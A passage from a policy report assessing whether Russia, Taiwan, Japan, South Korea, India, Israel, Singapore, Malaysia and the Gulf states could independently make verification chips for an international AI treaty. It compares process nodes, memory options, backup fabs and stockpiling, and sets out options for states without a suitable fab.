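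The plans for machines are less advanced. The industry ministry has written a specification for a 90nm scanner and was still choosing a contractor in September. A road map published by a state physics institute in 2025 proposed a 40nm machine by 2028 and a 28nm one by 2032. Both would use extreme-ultraviolet light, which is far harder to work with than the deep-ultraviolet light other countries use at those nodes. Given the programme's record, there is little reason to expect either machine on time.

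In response, the government plans to merge Mikron, NM-Tech and eventually Angstrem into a single company led by Sberbank. The company is to receive a trillion roubles (about $13.5 billion) of investment by 2030, three-quarters of it from the state budget. One goal is for domestic suppliers to provide at least 70% of key equipment, materials and chemicals by 2030 (Dexter (2026), in *России понадобятся миллионы кремниевых пластин, наиболее востребованные техпроцессы — 45-65 нм*). A merger would make it easier for the government to reserve wafers, but it wouldn't produce the tools the industry lacks.

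### Independence grades and Chinese supplies

Order size affects Russia's grades more than those of the other countries assessed so far, because Mikron produces chips so slowly that its stocks would run out before it finished a large order. No supervised run has confirmed any of these grades.

| Node | Russia, ten wafers | Russia, 19,000 wafers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350nm | 3 | 3 | Domestic companies make suitable photoresist, and old tools are easier to repair |
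| 180nm | 3 | 2 | A large order would take longer than imported photoresist keeps |
| 130nm | 2 | 2 | Rests on NM-Tech's own account of its process |
| 90nm | 2 | 2 | Small output, and probably little backup for the finest layers |

Belarus reaches grade 2 at 350nm and has no fab at the finer nodes. With Russian materials, it could probably reach grade 3. Neither country reaches grade 4 yet. They are most likely to do so at 350nm, once fabs are using the new lithography machine and domestic toolmakers can supply equipment for the other steps, such as ion implantation.

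If China were also a party to the treaty, it could pressure Russia by withholding materials or parts. Russia could reduce this risk by finishing its chips before the agreement took effect and storing enough spares. It would still be vulnerable if it later needed more replacements, or if the treaty required a new chip every few years.

Tampering is less of a concern for most imports. A Chinese supplier can spoil a batch of photoresist, but it can't use photoresist to add a hidden circuit. Masks and ready-made circuit blocks carry a greater risk because they contain parts of the design. A cautious Russian government would make its own masks, or check imported ones against the layout, and would avoid memory blocks from Volga's Chinese partners.

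The United States would have another reason to object to Russia making a third, independent chip. If a device follows the majority of three processors, and two come from Russia and China, those two countries could collude to outvote the American one. Russia's dependence on Chinese supplies would make American suspicions of collusion harder to dispel. Russia could still use its own chip to assure itself that the others were complying, but the tie-breaking chip would have to come from another country.

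## Assessing Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, India, Israel and others

A tie-breaking chip has to come from a state that neither the United States nor China suspects of helping the other. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have ample capacity to make one, but Japan and South Korea are US allies, and Beijing and Taipei dispute Taiwan's status. India and Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept, but India's only working logic fab is very small, and foreign companies own Singapore's fabs.

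The table lists the main fabs that can make logic between 28nm and 180nm. Most capacities are rough estimates, in 8-inch equivalents, and include lines that make other kinds of chips. The grades assume the 19,000-wafer order, and no supervised run has confirmed them.

| Economy | Fabs | Owner | Logic nodes | Wafers a month | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's mature lines | TSMC | 28–180nm | 1,100,000 | 3 |
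| Taiwan | UMC, Hsinchu and Tainan | UMC | 28–180nm | 500,000 | 3 |
| Taiwan | Powerchip | Powerchip | 28–180nm | 300,000 | 3 |
| Taiwan | Vanguard | Vanguard, part-owned by TSMC | 110–180nm | 240,000 | 3 |
| Japan | Renesas, three sites | Renesas | 40–180nm | 150,000 | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Japan | JASM, Kumamoto | TSMC, with Japanese minority partners | 12–28nm | 124,000 planned | 1 |
| Japan | USJC, Kuwana | UMC | 55–90nm | 80,000 | 1 |
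| South Korea | Samsung, Giheung | Samsung | 28–180nm | 300,000 | 3 |
| South Korea | DB HiTek | DB Group | 90–180nm | 155,000 | 3 |
| South Korea | SK keyfoundry | SK hynix | 110–180nm | 90,000 | 3 |
| India | Semi-Conductor Laboratory, Mohali | Indian government | 180nm | 700 | 2 |
| India | Tata, Dholera (under construction) | Tata | 28–110nm | 112,500 planned | none yet |
| Israel | Tower, Migdal HaEmek | Tower | 130–180nm | 40,000 | 3 |
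| Singapore | GlobalFoundries | Majority held in Abu Dhabi | 28–180nm | 280,000 | 1 |
| Singapore | UMC | UMC (Taiwan) | 22–130nm | 190,000 when full | 1 |
| Malaysia | SilTerra, Kulim | 60% Malaysian, 40% Chinese | 110–180nm | 40,000 | 3 |
| Malaysia | X-FAB, Kuching | X-FAB (Belgium) | 130–180nm | 30,000 | 1 |
| Gulf states | none known | | | | none |

### Taiwan's capacity

Taiwan's four large foundries could together start the 19,000-wafer order in about six hours. All four take outside orders and have long experience adapting other companies' designs.

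UMC had enough spare capacity for the order as recently as the spring. It shipped the equivalent of 1.13 million 300mm wafers in the second quarter of 2026 and used 85% of its capacity, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *聯華電子 (UMC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That implies a capacity of about 443,000 wafers a month, or almost a million in 8-inch equivalents. UMC's idle machines could have started all the wafers in the order in about four days, or in roughly a week using only those in Taiwan.

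The market has tightened since then. *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Taiwanese foundries have been raising prices since the start of 2026, as AI created demand for power and networking chips and Chinese foundries stopped cutting prices so aggressively. Vanguard expects mature-node chips to remain in short supply through 2027 (Chen, 2026, *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027*). Powerchip said early in 2026 that it would sell its newest fab to Micron, an American memory maker.

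Electricity may be a bigger weakness than photoresist or spare parts. Taiwan generates about half of its power from imported gas and stores less than two weeks' supply. In a blockade, the government would have to keep the fab powered for the two to three months that each wafer takes to make, probably by cutting off other users. The grade of 3 therefore applies to a loss of foreign parts and service, but not to a blockade.

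### Whether Taiwan could take part in a treaty

The People's Republic of China holds that Taiwan is part of its territory and that the government in Beijing is the only legal government of China. It opposes Taiwan joining organisations and treaties open only to states. The government in Taipei, formally the Republic of China, holds that it is sovereign and that neither government is subordinate to the other. The United States recognises Beijing as the sole legal government of China and acknowledges Beijing's position on Taiwan without endorsing it. It has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, but sells it weapons and deals with it through a nominally private institute.

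Beijing would therefore almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a state. Taiwan has joined some agreements under other descriptions. It entered the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which WTO rules allow.

Nuclear inspection is a closer precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped recognising Taipei's government in 1971, but its inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear material under older agreements, one of which includes the United States. A chip treaty could use a similar side agreement to let inspectors into a Taiwanese fab without making Taiwan a party to the treaty. Beijing has tolerated the nuclear arrangement, which restrains Taiwan, but it might object more to one that gave Taiwan an important role in a treaty between great powers.

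Taiwan's foundries could also sell chips to a party. The United States might accept them under the milder standard that Baker and colleagues describe, since it already relies on TSMC for most of its AI processors. China claims Taiwan as its territory but doesn't control its fabs, so a Taiwanese chip would fail Cankaya's rule for China as well as for the United States. China would also have reason to suspect that a Taiwanese tie-breaking chip was biased towards the United States, Taiwan's main arms supplier.

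Taiwan's government would have some control over any sale to China. In June 2025, it added SMIC and Huawei to its export-control list, so shipments of high-tech equipment to either company need a permit, according to Tom's Hardware. If China chose one of them to assemble the treaty's devices, Taiwan's government could delay the parts.

### Japan

Japan has the strongest claim to grade 4 of any country because its supply chain has the fewest gaps. Commercial fabs have also used Nikon's lithography machines for years at every node from 180nm to 28nm, while China's lithography machines are less proven.

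No fab is known to use only Japanese tools. Most buy at least some inspection machines from the American company KLA, and Japan's chemical companies purify cruder hydrofluoric acid that often comes from China. A small line could manage with simpler inspection and a stock of imported helium, and China's grade 4 is based on the same assumption. The table entry is "perhaps" because nobody has tried it.

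Renesas, which makes microcontrollers for cars, is the obvious Japanese manufacturer for a verification chip. Its products combine logic with flash memory, which Earl Grey needs, and many include security functions. With a tenth of its capacity, it could make the 19,000 wafers in about five or six weeks. Like Texas Instruments, it normally makes only its own products, so Japan's government would probably have to order the chip as a Renesas product.

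A fire at Renesas' Naka plant in March 2021 damaged about two dozen machines. Production resumed within a month and returned to its previous level after about three months. However, Renesas could buy replacement machines from any country, so the recovery is only weak evidence that Japan could rebuild a line by itself.

Japan has much less independence at 28nm. Renesas buys its 28nm chips from TSMC, and the only large 28nm logic fab in Japan is JASM's in Kumamoto. TSMC owns most of JASM, while Sony, Denso and Toyota have small stakes. Production began at the end of 2024, and the fab is due to reach a capacity of 55,000 300mm wafers a month. A second building is for much denser chips. Japan's government subsidised the fab heavily and could probably negotiate time on it, but TSMC owns the process recipes.

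Japanese-owned foundries are scarce at every node. Japan has about 11% of the world's mature logic capacity, but TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) put its share of foundry capacity at 2%. According to *The Chip Landscape*, 73 companies have fabs in Japan, and five of them have 58% of the capacity. Four of those five mainly make memory, image sensors or power chips, and the fifth is Renesas.

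The research firm IDC expects Japan's foundry capacity to grow about 10% a year from 2025 to 2029, compared with 2.8% in Taiwan, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). Most of that growth will come from TSMC and from Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to make 2nm chips. Neither will add much Japanese-controlled capacity at mature nodes.

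### South Korea

Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is at nodes between 6nm and 22nm, where Samsung and SK hynix make memory, according to *The Chip Landscape*. The rest is still more than enough for a treaty. DB HiTek could make the 19,000 wafers in about four days, and SK keyfoundry in less than a week. Both foundries use 200mm wafers and mostly make power and display chips, but they also offer logic processes. Neither has a 28nm process, but Samsung does. Samsung has been closing 200mm lines, so South Korea's capacity at 180nm is shrinking.

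South Korean fabs depend heavily on foreign supplies, and Japan has restricted some of them before. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan began requiring a separate permit for each export to South Korea of three materials, including certain photoresists and the hydrogen fluoride that fabs use to clean and etch wafers. The fabs kept running by using their stocks, finding other suppliers and switching to hydrofluoric acid from Korean companies. Japan removed the restrictions in 2023. Japan still granted some permits while the restrictions were in place, so this was a milder test than grade 3 requires, but it supports the view that a Korean fab could finish a small order after losing a supplier.

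### India's government fab at Mohali

The Indian government's Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali, northern India, mainly serves the space programme, the military and medical users. It has a 180nm logic line on 200mm wafers and a smaller line for tiny mechanical devices. Together the two lines could start about 750 wafers a month in 2023, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Preliminary Information Memorandum* (2023). The laboratory also packages and tests chips to military standards, so a verification chip could go from bare wafer to finished part at one government site.

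Machinist's *SCL issues tender for Rs 4000 crore semiconductor facility upgrade* (2025) reports that the government wants to raise capacity from 700 to 1,500 wafers a month. The ministry's memorandum said about 350 wafers a month were available for government users. If those users kept their 350 and the 19,000-wafer order got the rest, the order would take four and a half years at the present capacity and almost a year and a half after the upgrade. Either way, production would outlast any stock of imported photoresist, so Mohali reaches only grade 2.

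Making ten wafers for Cankaya's "instructor" processors would be easy by comparison, and Mohali could plausibly reach grade 3 for that task. The laboratory also has experience with outside designs. PSU Connect's *Government commits Rs 4500 crore for SCL Mohali modernization* reports that it has made 56 student-designed chips under a national training programme. The main risk is a breakdown, because the old machines often need repairs, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*.

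India's plans for Mohali vary widely in scale. In November 2025, technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised 45 billion rupees (about $500 million) over three years and said output had to rise 100-fold, according to Rediff's *SCL Mohali Modernization*. That would mean about 70,000 wafers a month, while the tender would only double capacity. The government has asked Punjab for another 25 acres, which suggests the larger target would need a new fab. It has also said it will not privatise the laboratory (Digital India's *Government of India to invest ₹4,500 crore for modernization of SCL Mohali*).

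The upgrade includes software that tracks wafers and helps automate the machines. Its supplier might be able to interfere with production, so India would need to examine the software before using the line for a treaty. The American toolmaker Applied Materials is one of the lowest bidders for the upgrade's three contracts, according to *Tata, Cyient and Applied Materials units shortlisted as L1 bidders*. The larger capacity does not seem to be running yet.

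### The Tata fab at Dholera

India's first large logic fab was still under construction in December 2026. Tata Electronics is building it at Dholera, Gujarat, to process 50,000 300mm wafers a month at nodes from 28nm to 110nm, according to the India Semiconductor Mission's *Scheme statistics*. Powerchip licenses the processes to Tata and helps with design, construction and engineering (Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, PSMC complete tech transfer pact for fab*).

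Tata originally aimed for commercial production by the end of 2026. Vaishnaw now expects it in mid-2028, and the fab will start mainly at 90nm, according to TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026). Tata responded that it had always planned to begin with 55nm and 90nm and add 28nm later. That is a normal way to transfer a process, and 90nm would be dense enough for Earl Grey. But a treaty party that needed Indian 28nm chips should expect them no earlier than 2029.

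Tata's leadership said that the fab was on track to meet its commitments, and Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reports that construction is at an advanced stage. Both are compatible with a 2028 opening, because installing machines and qualifying a process can easily take a year or more after the building is finished. According to the same article, Sumitomo Chemical of Japan will supply photoresist and other chemicals, and Fujifilm plans a materials plant nearby. Nexperia is preparing to make power transistors at the fab, which would leave less room for logic.

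Tata would own the fab, but the fab would reach grade 2 only if Indian engineers could run it without Powerchip. Tata has sent "a couple of hundred" people to Taiwan for training, and a person familiar with the programme called talent the biggest gap, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*. A fab of this size usually needs well over a thousand skilled staff.

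India is further ahead in packaging. Two plants began commercial production in September 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*). One is in Mohali but is unrelated to the government fab there. Tata's packaging plant in Assam has a planned capacity of 15.6 billion chips a year, enough to package 20 million in half a day.

India's second subsidy programme, worth 1.275 trillion rupees (about $14 billion), is poorly suited to a treaty. The India Semiconductor Mission requires a silicon fab to have capacity for at least 40,000 300mm wafers a month, so a small government fab like the one in the earlier examples would not qualify.

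### Israel

Tower Semiconductor's fab in Migdal HaEmek, in northern Israel, could make the 19,000 wafers in about two weeks. Tower is an Israeli foundry that specialises in analogue, radio and optical chips. Its Migdal HaEmek fab runs processes at 130nm and older, while its 65nm process runs in Japan. Tower also licensed the original 180nm process to India's Mohali laboratory, so the two sites might need fewer changes than most to make the same design. Intel's fabs in Israel are too advanced for a simple verification chip.

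Intel agreed in 2022 to buy Tower for $5.4 billion but gave up in August 2023 because Chinese regulators had not approved the deal. China's merger law applied because Tower had enough sales there. The outcome kept Tower independent, which helps Israel's grade, but it also shows that a foreign government can influence a foundry it doesn't own. Israel's close relationship with Washington would probably make Beijing distrust an Israeli tie-breaking chip.

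### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore has more than enough capacity but controls hardly any of it. GlobalFoundries opened a $4 billion fab there in 2023, which added capacity for 450,000 wafers a year, according to Tom's Hardware. UMC's newest fab in Singapore was due to start volume production at 22nm and 28nm in 2026, with an initial 30,000 wafers a month. Vanguard and NXP are building another, for nodes from 40nm to 130nm, and aim for 55,000 wafers a month by 2029.

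Singapore once had a national foundry, Chartered Semiconductor. Temasek, the state investment company, sold it to Abu Dhabi in 2009, and it became part of GlobalFoundries. Singapore would now reach grade 2 only if it bought back a fab or built one. It has good relations with both the United States and China, so it could be a reasonable place for inspectors from both countries to watch a shared production run.

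Malaysia's SilTerra is mostly Malaysian-owned, unlike the region's other fabs, which are foreign-owned. The Malaysian company DNeX bought 60% of it from the country's sovereign wealth fund in 2021, and a Beijing investment fund bought the other 40%. SilTerra takes outside orders and could make the 19,000 wafers in about two weeks. Malaysia also has one of the world's largest packaging industries, although much of that is foreign-owned too. The Malaysian majority is enough for grade 2, but a shareholder with 40% can often block major decisions, and the United States would want to know which decisions the Chinese fund could block. Malaysia could partly address that concern by buying out the fund before production began.

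### The Gulf states

The Gulf states are likely to matter to a treaty because of their data centres. The United Arab Emirates plans an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, and the Saudi state company Humain has plans on a similar scale. If each accelerator uses about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, five gigawatts would run 2.5 million accelerators. Giving each a 25mm² verification chip would take only about 2,400 wafers.

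No Gulf state is known to have a fab that could make them. Abu Dhabi's majority stake in GlobalFoundries gives it influence over fabs in the United States, Germany and Singapore, but those countries' governments could stop production or exports. Abu Dhabi therefore gets no grade for the stake, although it might help Abu Dhabi reserve wafers.

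## Choosing a process node the parties can share

A common node has practical advantages, though the parties don't strictly need one. Their chips would be close enough in size, speed and supply voltage for one circuit board design to work with any of them. Inspectors could use the same laboratory methods on all the chips, and no party's chip would be much harder to examine than the others. If one state instead made a design such as Earl Grey at 180nm and another made it at 65nm, the two chips would still produce the same outputs, provided the slower one was fast enough.

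A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Agree on the size of the order and the lowest independence grade each party will accept for its own chip.
2. Strike out every node that a required party can't reach at that grade.
3. Check that the remaining nodes offer the memory, density and speed the chip needs.
4. Check that each party has a second fab at the node.
5. Check how long the fabs are likely to keep running it.

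If no node survives, the parties can accept a lower grade, order fewer chips or excuse a party from making its own.

### The parties and the nodes

The grades below come from the country assessments and assume an order of 19,000 wafers. A number in brackets is the grade for an order of ten wafers, shown only where it is higher. An asterisk means the grade depends on companies that mainly make their own products, so a government would have to negotiate for access.

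| Party or possible supplier | 180nm | 130nm | 65nm | 40nm | 28nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3* | 3 | 3 | 3* | 3* |
| China | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| European Union | 3 | 3 | 3* | 3* | 3* |
| Russia | 2 (3) | 2 | none | none | none |
| India | 2 (3) | none | none yet | none yet | none yet |
| United Kingdom | none | none | none | none | none |
| Japan | 3* | 3* | 3* | 3* | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
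| Taiwan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Israel | 3 | 3 | none | none | none |
| Malaysia | 3 | 3 | none | none | none |
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Memory for keys and code

A verification chip has to keep its program and its secret keys when the power is off. The simplest place for the program is read-only memory, whose contents the designers draw into the masks. Any logic fab can make this memory, nobody can rewrite it later, and an inspector can compare it with the published design. However, correcting an error in the program takes new masks and new chips.

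Keys differ from chip to chip, so they can't be built into the masks. Most logic processes can make fuses, tiny elements that the chip changes permanently to record a key. The type of fuse matters because an attacker who opens the chip may be able to read some kinds under a microscope.

Flash memory can hold both code and keys. It lets the parties correct the program after installation, but it may also let an attacker rewrite it. Flash is common from 180nm to 40nm but awkward at 28nm, where it takes about 40 masks, according to Yole Group's *With early adopters such as STMicroelectronics and NXP*. Some foundries have therefore turned to newer memories that store data as a change in magnetism or electrical resistance. TSMC makes the resistive kind at 40nm, 28nm and 22nm, Yole Group reports. The Taiwanese foundry UMC still offers flash at 28nm, according to Tom's Hardware.

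If the chip uses only read-only memory and fuses, its memory doesn't rule out any of the five nodes. If it needs flash, 28nm becomes doubtful for China, because SMIC's 28nm flash process was still in development at the end of 2025. The older nodes are safer, because Hua Hong, SkyWater and Mikron all have processes with flash or a similar memory.

The need for transistor density could outweigh all these considerations. A guarantee processor that handled an accelerator's network traffic would need a 28nm process, which would exclude Russia and, for now, India.

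### A second fab

A second fab protects a party against fire, sabotage or a change of owner. At 130nm, the United States has SkyWater's two sites and China has several manufacturers. Russia and India each have only one fab that makes 180nm logic.

A backup fab is useful only if it has already made and tested the chip. TrendForce notes that a new design typically takes nearly a year to reach mass production, and moving a chip to a different company's process counts as a new design. Qualifying two fabs at the start would require a second set of masks and more engineering, which is a small cost at 180nm or 130nm.

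### How long the old lines will last

Most 180nm fabs, and many 130nm ones, use 200mm wafers, and two of the world's largest chipmakers are closing 200mm fabs. TSMC had four in Taiwan in August 2025 (Lee, Reuters), and one of them, Fab 5, will stop production by the end of 2027 (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Phases Out Legacy Production*, 2025). Samsung halted one of its three 200mm lines in 2026 and has told customers it will close the other two by the end of 2030 (Jo, *AI power chip boom revives 8-inch fabs*, 2026).

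Samsung's decision shows why a treaty meant to last a decade can't rely on a foundry's current plans. In November 2025, TSMC reportedly intended to cut about 30% of its 200mm lines over the long term, but neither it nor Samsung planned to leave the business completely (TrendForce's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Cut 8-Inch Wafer Output, Boosting Korea's DB HiTek* (2025)). Within a year, Samsung had set a date for leaving.

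The world's total 200mm capacity is falling only slowly because smaller companies are expanding. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) forecast a 2.4% fall in 2026, and *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) forecast about 3%. Jo reports that DB HiTek, the South Korean foundry, plans to grow from 154,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by 2028.

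Power chips for AI servers are the main reason to expand. They would gain little from smaller transistors, so they can stay on old lines. Samsung's 200mm lines had been running at only about 70% of capacity because image sensors and display drivers were moving to 300mm wafers, according to TrendForce's *Global 8-Inch Wafer Market Tightens* (2026). Lines at other foundries have since filled with power chips.

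This demand helps a treaty by keeping old fabs open, but a fab that converts to power chips may let its logic process lapse. The treaty's chips would also compete for wafers with parts for the AI servers they are supposed to monitor. An agreement that slowed data centre construction would free some fab capacity but also weaken the reason for keeping it.

The age of the equipment is another limit. TrendForce reports that nearly half the tools in China's 200mm fabs are more than ten years old, and that the fabs depend on second-hand dealers for lithography and etching machines. New tools take more than 18 months to arrive.

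Foundries raised their prices by an average of 5% to 15% between the first and second quarters of 2026 (TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026)). TSMC plans to raise mature-node prices in January 2027, its first such increase in more than three years (TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026)). TrendForce forecasts that prices across the industry will rise 5% to 20% in 2027, with the steepest increases for 200mm wafers (TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026)). Even a 20% increase would add less than $4 million to an order of 19,000 wafers, so a treaty party should worry more about how long it would wait for its wafers.

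A node can also stay in production after its 200mm lines close if fabs run it on 300mm wafers. SMIC's Tianjin fab offers both 180nm and 130nm on 300mm wafers, and Texas Instruments runs 130nm on that wafer size. Vanguard's new Singapore fab will cover 130nm to 40nm, partly with machines from TSMC (Finviz's *Taiwan Semiconductor Shrinks Old Chip Lines, Goes All-In On Next-Gen Tech*). 130nm therefore looks likely to stay in production longer than 180nm outside China.

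Lines that use 300mm wafers are also at some risk of cuts. TSMC plans to reduce mature-node capacity at one of its large 300mm sites by 15% to 20% (Lai and Hsu, *TSMC to Cut Fab14 Mature-Node Capacity by 15%-20%*, 2026). Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the expansion in 300mm mature-node capacity, according to TrendForce. In ten years, China may have more fabs at every node considered here, and the other parties may have fewer.

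### Reserving wafers and storing chips

Cankaya wants verification hardware to come from existing supply chains that can expand quickly. Because 200mm lines are almost full, a government would have to arrange capacity in advance, usually through a long-term contract with money paid up front. GlobalFoundries relies on such prepayments to support its investment, Tom's Hardware reports. According to TechSpot, TSMC asks for cash when an order exceeds the customer's credit limit. Paying in cash would be easier for a government than for a small chip designer.

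The chips would require few wafers. If the world added ten million accelerators a year and each needed a 25mm² chip, a party would have to reserve about 800 wafers a month. That is 0.5% of DB HiTek's capacity, but more than a quarter of the capacity of Russia's Mikron if it still makes only 3,000 wafers a month.

The contract should also cover what happens if the fab closes. TSMC gave Fab 5's customers a little over two years' notice, a schedule for final orders and help moving their products. A treaty could require three or four years' notice, the right to a large final order and a copy of the process recipe. Because a foundry is not a party to the treaty, governments would have to write these duties into their contracts or laws.

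Storing finished chips is simpler, and chips sealed in dry packaging generally keep for ten years or more. If 1% of 20 million installed chips failed each year, fifteen years of replacements would take three million chips, or about 2,900 extra wafers. Chips for five years of new accelerators would take another 48,000 wafers, costing roughly $50 million before packaging.

The main risk of a stockpile is that someone finds a flaw in the design, which could make every stored chip worthless. A party could limit the loss by keeping part of the stock as unfinished wafers without their upper wiring layers, since engineers can fix some errors by changing those layers. It should also write the secret keys to the chips only when it installs them, so that a thief who broke into the store would learn nothing useful.

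### Three groups of parties

The next table applies the grades to three groups, and adds a version of the third in which Britain does not make its own chip.

| Parties | 19,000 wafers, grade 3 | 19,000 wafers, grade 2 | Ten wafers, grade 3 | Limiting party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | all five nodes | all five nodes | all five nodes | United States |
| Those two, the EU and Russia | none | 180nm, perhaps 130nm | 180nm | Russia |
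| Those four, India and the United Kingdom | none | none | none | United Kingdom |
| The same six, but with no British chip | none | 180nm | 180nm | India and Russia |

**The United States and China.** All five nodes are possible, but the United States has an American-owned foundry only between 65nm and 130nm. For a simple chip, 130nm is probably the best choice because SkyWater can make it at two sites, China might be able to make it entirely with domestic tools, and laboratories can examine it fairly easily. An order for Earl Grey would be a tenth as large at 65nm, but SkyWater could make it only in Austin.

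If the United States accepted grade 1, it could also use Samsung's 28nm process in Texas. That would be worthwhile only for a large chip such as the network processor. If both sides insisted on grade 4, no node would qualify, because the United States doesn't make the lithography machines.

**Adding the EU and Russia.** Including Russia rules out 65nm and below, and Russia's 130nm process is unconfirmed, which leaves 180nm. Accepting grade 2 for Russia would allow a full order instead of a few wafers, but Mikron would need about a year to fill it, even if its expansion has gone to plan. Russia would bear most of the risk, since a supplier could cut off its fab halfway through the order.

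Moving to 180nm would also rule out the United States' best option, because SkyWater's densities start at 130nm. The United States would have to use GlobalFoundries' foreign-owned Vermont fab or negotiate with a company such as onsemi or Microchip. It may be better to let Russia use 180nm while the other three use 130nm. The boards would then need room for a chip almost twice as large, and all the chips would have to run at the speed of the slowest.

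**Adding India and the United Kingdom.** Britain has no logic fab, so including it rules out every node, even if the parties accept a lower grade. If Britain agreed to use another country's chip, India would limit the group to 180nm, and its government fab at Mohali would take years to make the full order. Tata's fab is planned to cover 28nm to 110nm, so waiting for it wouldn't make 130nm possible. It might make 90nm possible from 2028, but Russia's output at that node is small.

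For this group, ordering fewer wafers would help more than accepting a lower grade. Every party except Britain could make ten wafers at 180nm and reach grade 3. Ten wafers would be enough for Cankaya's "instructor" processors, but not for putting a chip beside every accelerator.

### Options for a state without a suitable fab

A state in Britain's position can **order from an ally**, which the standard described by Baker and colleagues would allow. Britain could, for example, have a chip made at SkyWater or in Dresden. But the ally could alter the chip or put its own needs first, and even a friendly supplier may leave the business. Samsung's exit from the 8-inch foundry business is forcing South Korean chip designers to look for other foundries when those are nearly full (Wang, 2026, *Samsung to exit 8-inch foundry business by 2030, report says*).

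The state can also **buy chips from several rivals and compare the outputs**. The comparison would miss a flaw that all the chips shared, which is a real possibility if they use the same open design. The state also needs a trustworthy way to compare the outputs, although officials could check a few short digital fingerprints on paper.

A third option is to **build a small state fab**. India has promised to spend about $500 million on its fab at Mohali, which gives an idea of the cost. At the capacity in the published tender, that fab could make 19,000 wafers in just over a year if it made nothing else. Spread over 20 million chips, $500 million is $25 per chip, or a thousandth of the price of a $25,000 accelerator.

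The main drawbacks of a new fab are therefore the years it takes to build and staff and its continued dependence on foreign machines, not its cost. Second-hand machines from the lines that Samsung and TSMC are closing could make the fab cheaper, but Angstrem-T's bankruptcy in Russia shows that buying a used line doesn't guarantee working chips.

Finally, a state can **accept inspection of another country's production**. Ilhan and colleagues propose a neutral inspection authority that states lacking the expertise could share, and ways for manufacturers to provide data without revealing trade secrets.

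Inspectors could still miss a well-hidden change. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers among the unsolved problems of hardware security, though they think extensive disclosure of designs and checks on the hardware might help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it is unclear what would give rivals confidence in a data centre's hardware, and that finding out might take years of collaboration. A simple 180nm chip should be much easier to verify, so it would be a sensible place to start.
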